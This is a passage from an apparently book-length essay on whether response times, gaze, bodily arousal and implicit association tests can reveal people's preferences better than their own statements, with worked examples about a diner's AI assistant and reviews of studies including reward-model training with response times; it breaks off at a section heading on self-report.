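A system can also use a signal for only one purpose. People control the Apple Vision Pro headset by looking at a button and tapping their fingers together. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2024), the headset doesn't share this eye input with apps, websites or Apple. The eye measurements it takes during setup stay on the device. Apps need the user's permission to receive data about her hands.

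Suppose the diner orders lunch through a menu app on the headset. She looks at the cake for a while, then looks at the salad and taps her fingers. The headset has to detect where she was looking when she tapped, but it sends the app only her choice of the salad. Magee and colleagues quote Apple as saying that it collects data on "what you select, not what you are looking at". The app can't weigh her look at the cake against her order, because it never receives that data.

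The app can still measure how long she took to choose, because it knows when it displayed the menu and when her selection arrived. She also has to trust Apple, since the headset reads her gaze and an update could change what happens to the reading, as with the cameras in cars. Magee and colleagues point out that keeping raw data on a device isn't enough if the device analyses them and sends the company its conclusions. Apple's promise not to share eye input at all therefore matters more than where the processing happens.

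Withholding gaze data also has a drawback, because the menu app then can't detect when a diner with a peanut allergy has missed the line that lists peanuts. The headset could make that check itself and warn her without sharing where she looked with the app.

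## What response times and gaze show about a choice

The menu app on the diner's headset doesn't receive data on where she looked, but it can measure how long she took to order. Psychologists have a fairly exact theory of response times, and it implies something definite about a diner who takes a long time to choose salad. An extension of the theory covers gaze, and it implies that a long look at the cake is weaker evidence of a hidden wish than it seems.

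### How the drift-diffusion model works

Suppose the diner is choosing between salad and cake. In the drift-diffusion model, she goes through these steps:

1. She reads the menu and takes in the options. This takes some "non-decision time", which the model counts separately.
2. She starts to compare the dishes, with a running total of zero. Evidence for salad raises the total, and evidence for cake lowers it.
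3. The total drifts upwards at an average rate of *v*, which is how much more she values salad than cake. If she prefers cake, *v* is negative and the total drifts down.
4. Noise also pushes the total up and down at random, perhaps because she happens to remember a soggy salad from last week.
5. If the total reaches +*a*, she orders the salad. If it reaches −*a* first, she orders the cake.

The threshold *a* represents her caution, since a higher threshold means she needs more evidence before she decides. When the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, three results follow:

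- She picks the dish she prefers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*)), taking *v* as positive.
- Her mean decision time is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.
- If salad counts as +1 and cake as −1, her mean choice is tanh(*av*). Her mean choice divided by her mean time is therefore *v*/*a*.

The table applies these formulas to four people who all prefer salad. The units of time are arbitrary.

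| Strength of preference (*v*) | Caution (*a*) | Picks salad | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 1 |

The first two rows show the main prediction, supported by many experiments, that people with stronger preferences choose faster and more consistently. The last two rows show the main difficulty, which is that caution also affects response time. A cautious person takes more than three times as long as a less cautious person with the same preference, and a hasty person with a weak preference answers in half the time of a more careful person with a strong one. If someone makes the same choice many times, an observer can separate strength from caution, because the person's mean choice depends on *av* and the ratio in the last column is *v*/*a*. The observer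 can't do this from a single response time, so it is much safer to compare one person's times with each other than with somebody else's.

### What a slow answer means

In the first lunch example, the woman took four seconds to say "salad" when she usually answers in one. If her running total starts at zero, the model doesn't support the conclusion that she was suppressing a wish for cake.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, for a given strength of preference and level of caution, the time a person takes is independent of which option they pick. Someone who prefers salad will sometimes order cake because of noise, but her mistaken orders take just as long on average as her correct ones. A slow answer therefore suggests that *v* is close to zero, but not that it is negative.

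Suppose the assistant thinks she could prefer either dish, strongly (*v* of 2 in size) or weakly (0.5), and considers all four possibilities equally likely. Her threshold is 1. If she says "salad", the chance that she prefers it is 86 per cent before the assistant takes her response time into account. If she answered very quickly, in 0.1 units of time, the chance is 92 per cent. If she took 2 units, which is slow for her, it is 75 per cent. It never falls below 73 per cent, however long she takes.

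An assistant with other evidence could still believe that she prefers cake. If years of lunches had convinced it that she was three times as likely to prefer cake as salad, a very slow "salad" would lower the probability of cake from 75 to 52 per cent. Cake would stay slightly ahead because of the earlier lunches. The slow answer would still count in favour of salad, though less than a quick one would.

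The model also explains why people spend the longest on choices that matter least to them. It takes a while to discover that two options are about equally good. People are also less consistent in such choices. If the person in the first row of the table made the same choice twice, she would give different answers 39 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the person in the second row. It is therefore reasonable for an assistant to ask "Are you sure?" after a slow answer, as long as it doesn't expect a particular correction.

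### A head start for one dish

The running total needn't start at zero. It might start closer to salad because the diner orders salad every day, or because the app selects it by default. If the total starts at *z*, the chance that she orders salad becomes (1 − e^(−2*v*(*a* + *z*)))/(1 − e^(−4*av*)).

Suppose she weakly prefers cake (*v* = −0.5) but starts halfway to salad (*z* = 0.5, with *a* = 1). She now orders salad 54 per cent of the time. The total has further to travel to reach cake, so her cake orders take 1.17 units of time on average, compared with 0.53 for salad, and most of her slow answers are for cake.

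So a head start for salad can lead her to order it even when she prefers cake. For any given strength of preference, though, a quick order for salad is still no better evidence that she prefers salad than a slow one. The head start does change how strong that evidence is. Without it, she is 2.7 times as likely to order salad if she weakly prefers salad as if she has an equally weak preference for cake. With it, she is only 1.6 times as likely to order salad if she prefers salad, but 4.5 times as likely to order cake if she prefers cake. An assistant looking for hidden preferences would do better to look for defaults and habits than for hesitation.

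It would also have to decide whether the habit is a distortion. If the app preselected salad for her, it probably is. But she may have made salad her usual order on purpose, so she wouldn't have to resist cake every day. The head start would then reflect what she decided to want, much like the recovering alcoholic's wish to commit himself in advance.

### Can response times overturn a majority of choices?

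The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about how people decide. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) examines what response times can reveal under far weaker assumptions. It considers someone who makes the same choice many times. How much more she likes one option than the other varies each time, and her preference is the average difference. The paper assumes that she answers faster when the difference is larger, but makes no assumption about how much faster.

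Choices alone don't reveal a preference under these assumptions. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her taste for risk varies, and she takes the certain payment 60 per cent of the time. On those occasions she likes it only slightly more than the gamble, but on some of the others she likes the gamble much more. On average she slightly prefers the gamble, so an analyst who only counted her choices would get her preference wrong.

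Their main theorem uses response times to guard against this mistake. Suppose she chooses *x* with probability *p* and *y* otherwise. Let F*x*(*t*) be the share of her *x* choices that she makes by time *t*, and F*y*(*t*) the same for *y*. Then she prefers *x*, or is at worst indifferent, if

F*y*(*t*) ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × F*x*(*t*) for every *t*.

In other words, by any cut-off time, the person must have chosen *x* at least as often as *y*. The proof relies on quicker choices coming from larger differences in liking. If this condition holds, differences of any given size or larger favour *x* at least as often as *y*. The average difference must therefore favour *x* or be zero.

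In the gambling example, her quickest choices are all for the gamble, because only the gamble is ever ahead by a wide margin. The certain payment fails the test, so the analyst can't conclude that she prefers it.

But the analyst can't conclude that she prefers the gamble either. The test has to hold at the longest response times, when it covers all her choices, so an option can pass only if she picks it at least half the time. Response times can therefore confirm the preference that most of her choices suggest, or leave that preference unconfirmed, but they can't establish the opposite preference.

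A better test would still need stronger assumptions to get round this limit. If the analyst knows only that stronger preferences produce faster answers, she can't rule out that a person's fastest choices reflect preferences only slightly stronger than the rest. All the preferences would then be about equally strong, and the option the person chose more often would have the higher average value.

There are two partial exceptions. If she chooses each option exactly half the time but is consistently slower to choose *y*, the theorem shows that she prefers *x*. Response times can also help when her choices go in a circle, so that she usually picks salad over soup, soup over cake, and cake over salad. If the theorem confirms the first two preferences, she must prefer salad to cake, even though she usually picks cake. Here response times overturn her majority choice between salad and cake by showing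 which of her own choices to trust.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that response times can reveal a person's preference between options she has never chosen between. If she is slow to choose salad over cake but quick to choose it over soup, she probably likes cake better than soup. The method assumes that the variation in her liking is symmetrical, and it compares a percentile of her response times, rather than the average, for each pair. The percentile depends on how often she picks salad. If she picks it over cake 80 per cent of the time, the analyst should take the time by which she has made the quickest 25 per cent of those salad choices (0.2/0.8). When people haven't stated a preference, this is a useful way to estimate one without contradicting anything they said.

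The theorem assumes that speed reflects strength of preference, which may not hold when someone has a head start towards one option. The diner who starts halfway to salad has chosen it more often than cake by every time cut-off, so she passes the test for preferring salad even though she prefers cake. An analyst might notice that her slow choices are mostly for cake, whereas without a head start the mix would be the same at every speed. The theorem also needs many repetitions of the same choice, so an assistant can't apply it to a single slow lunch order.

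### From one person to a survey

Survey researchers usually ask many people a question once, rather than asking one person many times. Suppose six people in ten mildly favour a policy and four strongly oppose it. The average preference may be against the policy even though most people favour it. If the opponents answer much faster, that suggests they feel more strongly.

In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test for surveys. They first tried it on questions with uncontroversial answers, such as which of two lines is longer, and it gave the expected results. They then asked a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about issues including inequality, gender discrimination and the environment. For almost 40 per cent of the questions, the test contradicted a statistically significant result based on answers alone.

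They suspect that some of these conflicts arose because people gave the socially acceptable answer. For example, some women might oppose gender quotas but feel they ought to support them. If they hesitate before saying yes, their response times will make support look weaker. This is probably the best evidence so far that response times can correct what people say, but the correction applies only to the group, because the test can't identify which women gave an answer they didn't believe. Someone who has given the acceptable answer many times may also give it quickly.

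The researchers did not adjust for differences in how quickly people respond, even when comparing young respondents with old ones, because they wanted to show that one simple method worked everywhere. They advise others to adjust for these differences. Averaging people's preferences also assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's. Even if it is, someone has to decide whether strength should count, which it does not in a referendum, where six mild supporters outvote four passionate opponents.

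Response times have also helped researchers who study happiness. Richer people report being happier, but each extra pound seems to make less difference as income rises. This pattern could reflect happiness itself or how people use the answer scale. Liu and Netzer (2023) used response times from a survey to compare average happiness between groups without assuming that happiness follows a particular distribution. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, applied a more general version of the method to the same survey. They could reject the hypothesis that extra income matters more to richer people, but not the hypothesis that it matters less.

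Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani criticise Liu and Netzer's tests for starting from the assumption that the conclusion of interest is true, so the data can reject that conclusion but not confirm it. The evidence against increasing returns to income is therefore stronger than the evidence for decreasing returns.

Benkert and colleagues also explain that what an analyst can learn from response times depends on how she assumes they relate to strength of preference. If she knew the exact relationship, she could reconstruct the whole distribution of preferences in a group. If she knows it only roughly, she can detect only the features of that distribution that don't depend on the missing details.

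One of their applications resembles the problem of the pre-ticked salad. Two versions of a form push people towards opposite answers, and the researcher wants to know how many people truly prefer each answer. If the two versions push an undecided person equally hard, the researcher can work this out from response times. Benkert and colleagues tested this on an existing experiment that also included a neutral version of the form, and their prediction closely matched what people chose on the neutral version.

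In another application, they used response times to predict which groups would respond most to an intervention before anyone had tried it. Groups with many nearly indifferent people should be the easiest to influence, and the predictions were right in the great majority of comparisons. A company could use the same method to find the customers who are easiest to persuade.

### Training AI systems on how long people take

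Developers often train chatbots by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score new answers, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The drift-diffusion model gives the same probabilities if the developer ignores response times, so it is a natural way to add response times to the usual method.

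Response times should help most when preferences are strong. If a shopper skips nearly everything an online shop recommends, her choices don't distinguish products she finds dull from those she hates, but she probably skips the hated ones faster. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues calculate how much each question contributes to an estimate of her preferences. With a threshold of 1, a choice alone contributes 0.79 when the preference strength *v* is 0.5 but only 0.07 when *v* is 2. If every question involves a preference that strong, adding response times raises the contribution from 0.07 to at least 0.48, nearly seven times as much, but they add little when preferences are weak.

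Several tests of this idea have used simulated people, which makes success easier. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni and colleagues used a large public collection of AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method, which uses response times as well as choices, recovered the underlying scores more accurately than a choice-only method. This shows that the method works if people behave like the model.

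*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences in score for the faster ones. On simulated data, this method matched the choice-only method with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. Real response times didn't help on MultiPref, a collection of 227 crowdworkers' judgements of chatbot answers.

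Other measures of preference strength did better than response times on this dataset. Four annotators judged each comparison, and Kaufmann and colleagues gained 3.0 percentage points on a standard test of reward models by treating agreement among the four as a sign of a clear preference. Using the annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

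The failure probably had a mundane cause. The annotators also had to rate how strong their preference was, judge the answers in several categories and justify their decisions, all of which took time. Simpler tasks have similar problems:

- **Reading speed.** Slow readers look indecisive. Kaufmann and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each annotator's times only with one another, but longer answers still take everyone longer to read.
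- **Difficulty.** Someone may need ten minutes to find the mistake in a long proof, then have no doubt which of two proofs is better.
- **Distraction.** A phone call in the middle of a comparison looks like a weak preference.

All three usually make preferences look weaker than they are, but they don't reverse which answer a person appears to prefer.

Echenique and colleagues had more success with real response times, on a simpler task. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They pooled the choices and tried to recover the group's average trade-off between money and waiting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their estimates reached about 0.998 with response times but levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone, however much data they added.

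That is a small gain on an already good score. The researchers also calculated the target from each participant's choices, so the experiment couldn't have shown that those choices were wrong. But it does support their main point that choices alone can give a distorted average when people differ. Their method keeps the direction of every choice and uses its response time to weight it, so it can change a group's result without reversing anyone's answer.

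The method also assumes that everybody is equally cautious. If opponents of a policy are simply hasty, their quick answers will look like strong feeling. In the table, the hasty person with a weak preference had a ratio of 1, twice that of someone with the same preference and ordinary caution.

Response times might also help a reward model adapt to a new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a model that reads a few of a person's comparisons and predicts the next one without further training. They proved that if it sees only choices, it will get some people's preferences wrong no matter how many examples it reads, and that adding response times can solve the problem. Their proof that choices are not enough covers a simplified single-layer model, so a larger one might manage without response times.

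### Looking as a cause of choosing

Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel extended the drift-diffusion model to gaze in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (2010). They asked 39 hungry students to rate snacks, then tracked their eyes while they chose between pairs of them. In their model, the evidence drifts towards whichever snack a person is looking at, because she partly discounts the value of the other. If S is the value of the salad and C the value of the cake, the drift towards salad is:

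- *d*(S − θC) while she looks at the salad
- *d*(θS − C) while she looks at the cake

Here *d* sets the overall speed, and θ is the weight she gives to the dish she isn't looking at. If θ were 1, gaze wouldn't matter. A θ of about 0.3 best fitted the students' choices.

The model accounted for two patterns. The students tended to choose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated both equally. They also tended to choose the one they looked at last, unless the other was much better. According to the model, people often decide while looking at the snack they pick because looking at it pushes the evidence over the threshold.

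Suppose the diner values the salad at 6 and the cake at 5. The drift is 4.5*d* towards salad while she looks at the salad, and 3.2*d* towards cake while she looks at the cake. If she divides her time equally, salad has a slight advantage. If she spends more than about 58 per cent of the time looking at the cake, the evidence favours cake on average, even though she values the salad more. The restaurant could cause this by putting a brighter light over the cake.

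Long looks at the cake could therefore predict that she will order it, even if she didn't want it beforehand. In experiments that predict preferences from gaze, such as the one by Chang and colleagues, some of the predictive power may come from looking that helped to produce the choice. If a website always puts one chatbot answer where people look first, both their gaze and their choices may shift towards it, and a reward model trained on both could rate that answer too highly because of its position.

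Suppose her gaze and her choice disagree, and she spends 70 per cent of the time looking at the cake but still orders the salad. For the evidence to have favoured salad on average, 0.51 × S must be greater than 0.79 × C, so she must value the salad at least one and a half times as much as the cake. Noise might also explain her order. But if something other than her liking for cake drew her eyes to it, her long look makes her choice of salad stronger evidence that she prefers salad. An assistant that ordered cake because of that look would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

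The argument is weaker if her eyes went to the cake because she already liked it. The model doesn't explain why people look where they do. They surely look at things they want, but also at things that puzzle or disgust them, and a recording of her gaze can't separate these causes. Researchers can learn more by controlling what people look at. In experiments published in 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel found that people were more likely to choose a snack if it stayed on the screen longer. Other experimenters have asked people to decide when their eyes rested on a particular option.

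An assistant could run a gentler test by having the menu app swap the positions of the dishes from day to day. If the diner keeps looking at the top of the screen, the layout is attracting her attention. If she keeps looking at the cake wherever it appears, something about the cake is attracting her attention, though she might be wondering whether it contains nuts.

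## What bodily arousal and reaction-time tests show when they contradict a report

The drift-diffusion model specifies how a preference affects the time a person takes to choose. Nobody has an equally exact theory of how wanting something affects pulse or sweating palms, so researchers usually start by checking whether these signals rise and fall with what people report. Psychologists call the degree of agreement concordance, and they have studied it most thoroughly for sexual arousal.

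### Genital response and reported arousal

In 2010, Meredith Chivers, Michael Seto and colleagues combined 132 laboratory studies from 1969 to 2007, covering 2,505 women and 1,918 men. The volunteers watched, heard, read or imagined something erotic while an instrument recorded their genital response. For men this was usually a gauge around the penis, and for women a small probe that shines light on the vaginal wall to detect changes in blood flow. They also reported how aroused they felt, by moving a lever during the film or giving a rating afterwards.

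The average correlation between genital response and report was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, which is 44 per cent for men and 7 per cent for women.

A low correlation shows that two measures are only weakly related, but not which of them is wrong, or whether either is, so this one doesn't mean that women's reports are wrong 93 per cent of the time.

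Most of the studies also compared people with each other, to see whether those with the strongest genital responses reported the most arousal. For a system that reads one person, it matters more whether her reports follow her own responses from one occasion to the next. The few studies that measured this found closer agreement, with correlations of 0.91 for men and 0.43 for women (83 and 18 per cent of the variance). *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* reported a more recent experiment, with correlations of 0.57 for men and 0.43 for women.

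### Why the two come apart

Researchers have tested whether women feel aroused but won't admit it, and the evidence is against it. *Mining the Gaps* (Diamond, 2026) reports that women who are more concerned with making a good impression don't show a larger gap between genital response and reported arousal.

The instruments explain part of the gap. Women may be unable to feel the changes in blood flow that the probe detects. In the few studies that measured genital temperature instead, the correlation for women was 0.55, about twice as high as with the probe. The correlation was also higher when women saw a greater variety of material, probably because both measures then varied more.

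Another idea is that men get more practice at noticing their own arousal because they can see an erection. But asking women to judge their genital sensations, instead of how aroused they felt, didn't improve the match. Evidence on body awareness is mixed. Diamond reports closer agreement among women who say they are good at perceiving bodily signals, whereas *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire* found agreement only among women who said they listened to their bodies less.

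Chivers and others have suggested that the vaginal response is largely a reflex. Lubrication protects against injury during penetration, including unwanted penetration, so evolution may have favoured women whose bodies respond to sexual cues whether or not they feel desire. In earlier experiments, heterosexual women responded to films of either sex, and slightly to films of mating bonobos. The more recent experiment found no response to animals, so the reflex may be more selective than it first appeared.

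Experience may also matter. Diamond explains that Chivers and Shari Blumenstock noticed a larger gap in heterosexual women than in lesbian and bisexual women. They point out that heterosexual women are less likely to have had consistent pleasure with the partners they prefer. A woman's genital response to a film of a man might therefore partly reflect her past sexual experiences with men, as well as her current interest in them.

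Some researchers still hold that the strength of the genital response depends directly on how strongly a person is sexually motivated. *Sexual Motivation (Desire)* describes one such model, in which a single brain state produces both the genital response and the urge to approach someone. But the model treats the genital response as a reflex and approaching as voluntary. So even if the model is right, a perfect measurement of someone's motivation wouldn't reveal what she has decided to do about it.

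### Arousal without desire, and desire without arousal

Sexual assault provides the clearest evidence that arousal doesn't show what someone wants. *Victim Sexual Arousal During Nonconsensual Sex* (2024) gathered data from studies of 136 male and 250 female survivors and confirmed that both men and women can respond genitally during assault. The studies' methods differed too much for the review to estimate how often this happens, but even one well-documented case would rule out inferring "she wanted it" from "she was aroused". On most theories of consent, that inference wouldn't matter anyway.

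Absence of arousal is also an unreliable guide to what people want, since men with erectile difficulties can desire sex without getting an erection. Drugs can change the physical response without changing the feeling. In trials, sildenafil (Viagra) and similar drugs generally increased women's genital response but not how aroused they felt.

*How Women With Sexual Interest/Arousal Disorder Experience Genital Arousal and Responsive Desire*, a summary from the International Society for Sexual Medicine, describes a 2024 study of women with and without a disorder of sexual interest or arousal. Among women with the disorder who were unhappy in their relationships, greater genital arousal went with less desire for their partner, possibly because of bad past experiences. A system that took more arousal to mean more desire would be wrong about these women, and a more sensitive instrument would not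 correct the error.

Men's genital responses match their reports more closely than women's do, so it may seem safer to trust the measurement when a man's report conflicts with it. Gerulf Rieger and colleagues took roughly this approach in 2005, when they showed erotic films to men who described themselves as bisexual. Some responded genitally much more to men and others much more to women, although both groups reported similar arousal to men and women. The researchers concluded that the men had either exaggerated their feelings or suppressed their genital responses. The *New York Times* covered the study under a headline that began "Straight, Gay or Lying?"

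A later study that recruited only men who had had relationships with both sexes did find bisexual patterns of genital arousal. In 2020, *Robust evidence for bisexual orientation among men* analysed data from 474 men. Their genital responses correlated strongly (0.84) with where they placed themselves on the Kinsey scale, which runs from exclusively heterosexual to exclusively homosexual.

Diamond complains that the later researchers believed bisexual men only once the gauge readings matched their reports, and never considered that both measures might be accurate, but about different things. The complaint is fair, but the 2020 result still matters to anyone who trusts instruments over people. It shows that, by the sceptics' own standard, it was a mistake to treat the 2005 readings as evidence that bisexual men didn't exist.

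Pupil dilation is even harder to interpret. In the studies that *Measurement of Sexual Interests with Pupillary Responses* reviews, heterosexual women's pupils sometimes widened more for men, sometimes more for women, and sometimes equally for both.

### Reading emotions from hearts and faces

A genital gauge measures something fairly specific to sex, whereas skin conductance and pupil size respond to almost any strong feeling, good or bad. It is less clear whether heart rate distinguishes good feelings from bad ones. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists it among the measures that do, but that is easier to believe of volunteers sitting still and looking at pictures than of a diner whose heart may be racing because she is delighted, furious, or has just run from the bus.

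In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 studies that induced emotions in healthy adults, to test whether anger, fear and sadness each have a bodily "fingerprint" that several measures together might detect. Emotions clearly affected the body, but the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. The changes also varied a great deal within a single emotion, and the method of inducing it, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine something, explained little of that variation.

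Siegel and colleagues think we should expect this, because the body prepares for action. A diner angry about overcooked fish might shout, cry, or smile stiffly and ask for the bill, and these actions place different demands on her heart.

Defenders of bodily fingerprints for emotions, such as the psychologist Robert Levenson, reply that laboratory emotions may be too weak to produce them. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a study in which volunteers wore sensors in everyday life and reported how they felt when their heart activity changed substantially while they were keeping still. Each person had several recurring bodily patterns, but the number of patterns and the emotions that accompanied them varied from person to person. This only partly answers Levenson, since most people are rarely very frightened in everyday life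 either.

Faces carry more information, but less than people often expect. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, who started with differing views, reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found that people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they aren't angry, for instance when concentrating.

Suppose a diner is angry at 10 of 100 lunches and scowls at 3 of those 10. She also scowls at 5 of the other 90 because the print on the menu is small. If her assistant treats every scowl as a sign of anger, it will miss her anger at 7 of the 10 lunches and misread 5 of her 8 scowls.

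Even actors don't consistently make the expected face for an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise in a moderately consistent and distinctive way.

AI systems can pick up subtler patterns. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to short clips. The participants' descriptions of their feelings varied along 21 dimensions, and their faces predicted at least 12 of these. That is many more than the six or so basic emotions that older research looked for, but people also reported feelings that their faces didn't reliably show.

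A pattern across thousands of videos does not make a system accurate about one person at one moment. Even the best version of the pop-up help system that Liu and colleagues tested often misjudged whether people needed help.

### Systems that learn from what people say

To train a system to recognise anger, an engineer needs recordings labelled "angry". *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a list of emotions, choose films or music that they expect to produce clear cases of each, and train software to tell the resulting recordings apart. The paper also reports a test in which software grouped recordings without any labels. The groups didn't match the familiar emotion categories well, because those categories had come from the researchers' list and not from the recordings.

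The label a system is scored against is often the person's own report, as in the chatbot study by Chang and colleagues. If such a system is "80 per cent accurate", its maker can't cite that figure as a reason to believe the system over the person, because the scoring counts every disagreement with the report as a mistake.

An engineer could partly solve this problem by training the system on people who have no reason to hide their feelings, then applying it to people who do. This works only if the link between feeling and signal is the same in both groups, which is doubtful. Hiding a feeling takes effort and can be stressful, and both effort and stress affect the pupils and skin.

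Another option is to score the system on what people do later. If it predicts that the diner will order cake tomorrow and she does, her choice supports the prediction without a report from her. But people sometimes seek out things they don't enjoy.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating liking from wanting, which usually occur together. Liking is the pleasure of getting something. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, as the smell of coffee might on someone passing a café. This kind of wanting differs from a considered desire, like wanting to eat less sugar, and can conflict with one.

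Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by hand. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as ever. In later experiments, animals with extra dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

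Most of this evidence comes from animals, and researchers have to assume that lip-licking indicates pleasure. But something similar seems to happen in people. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start gambling or shopping compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine. Many people with addictions also crave a drug more as they come to enjoy it less.

If the diner's pupils widen when she sees the cake, that is at best a sign of wanting in Berridge's sense. She hasn't tasted it yet, so the widening can't show how much she enjoys it. The same caution applies to the brain activity that Knutson and colleagues used to forecast crowdfunding, because it occurs when people anticipate a reward. For most foods, wanting is probably a decent guide to liking. It is likely to mislead most when someone has reason to distrust her cravings, which is also when she is most likely to say she doesn't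 want the thing.

### Turning reaction times into an attitude

The implicit association test, or IAT, is designed to measure attitudes without asking about them. Suppose the diner takes one about cake and salad. Pictures of the two dishes and words such as "peace" and "agony" appear on a screen one at a time, and she sorts them as fast as she can with two keys. In one round, cake shares a key with good words and salad with bad words. In another, the dishes swap keys. If she sorts faster when cake and good words share a key, this is scored as an implicit preference for cake.

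Her score, called *D*, is the difference between her average times in the two rounds divided by the standard deviation of her times, a measure of how much they vary. If she averages 700 milliseconds when cake is paired with good words and 850 when salad is, and the standard deviation is 300, *D* is (850 − 700)/300, or 0.5 in favour of cake. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people who are slow at everything from getting extreme scores. The full procedure calculates *D* separately for two sets of trials and averages the results.

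The test seems most promising for people who haven't made up their minds. In 2008, Silvia Galdi, Luciano Arcuri and Bertram Gawronski studied residents of an Italian city who were arguing over enlarging a US military base. The residents took a version of the test and answered questions about the base, then did both again a week later. Only stated attitudes predicted the later opinions of residents who had already decided, while only the test predicted those of the undecided.

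The undecided residents had no stated preference for the test to contradict. The result therefore supports using the test to guess what an undecided person will come to prefer, but not to overrule a preference she has stated.

The reaction-time test has also fared less well in elections. Friese, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?*, followed 3,594 American voters in 2008, of whom 303 were undecided when they took the test. It correctly classified 72 per cent of the undecided voters' eventual choices between Barack Obama and John McCain. Although these voters couldn't say how they would vote, their ratings of how warmly they felt towards each candidate correctly classified 82 per cent of their choices, and adding the test didn't improve that figure.

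Other studies fall in between. *Decisions among the Undecided* (Lundberg and Payne, 2014) used a nationally representative sample for the same election and found that implicit attitudes predicted votes about equally well for decided and undecided people. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior* (Raccuia, 2016) found that in Swiss referendums, the test and self-report predicted votes equally well among the undecided, while self-report did better among the decided.

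The test predicts behaviour weakly across many topics. Anthony Greenwald, who led the team that created it, combined 122 reports with colleagues in 2009 and found an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour and judgements, or about 7 per cent of the variance. In 2019, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 reports on relations between social groups and found an average of about 0.10, or 1 per cent of the variance. The test predicted slightly more than self-report alone, and results varied widely between studies. Its defenders argue that even a small effect matters when it influences millions of decisions. That may justify using the test to study a society, but it doesn't give an employer good reason to believe an applicant's score over what she says.

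If implicit measures captured a hidden cause of behaviour, changing people's scores should change what they do. In 2019, Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants. Many procedures shifted the scores, usually slightly, but the shifts didn't lead to corresponding changes in behaviour. Most of the studies lasted a single session and the measures are noisy, so the studies could have missed a real effect.

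### Whether the score is someone's real attitude

An IAT score is also not very stable. When people take the test twice, their scores typically correlate at only about 0.5. A diner who scored as preferring cake on Monday could easily score as preferring salad on Thursday, even if her tastes hadn't changed.

Andrew Karpinski and James Hilton raised a deeper doubt in 2001. They gave students an IAT about apples and candy bars, then let them choose one to take. The students' stated opinions of the two foods predicted which they took, but their IAT scores didn't. Karpinski and Hilton suggested that the test may measure associations a person has absorbed from her surroundings. Someone who has heard all her life that apples are good for her may be quick to pair apples with good words, even if she prefers candy bars.

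Reaction times can't establish that an association is a person's *real* attitude, even if defenders are right that it is part of her psychology wherever she got it. A woman who grew up among racists may be quicker to pair white faces with good words even though she has spent years rejecting that association. Her score could be a useful warning to her about snap judgements, but it doesn't show that her considered view is a pretence.

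People may also be aware of the associations that an Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their own results on several IATs about social groups before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the results often differed from the attitudes the same people reported. They apparently knew about their spontaneous reactions but left them out when asked for their opinions.

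## How reliable people's statements about their own preferences are

Bodily signals and reaction-time tests have weaknesses, but they might still be more reliable than people's statements if people often misreport what they want. The best-known evidence against self-report comes from experiments in which people gave confident but mistaken accounts of their own choices. Most of their mistakes were about why they preferred something, which matters less to the diner's assistant than what she prefers.

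### Getting the reasons wrong

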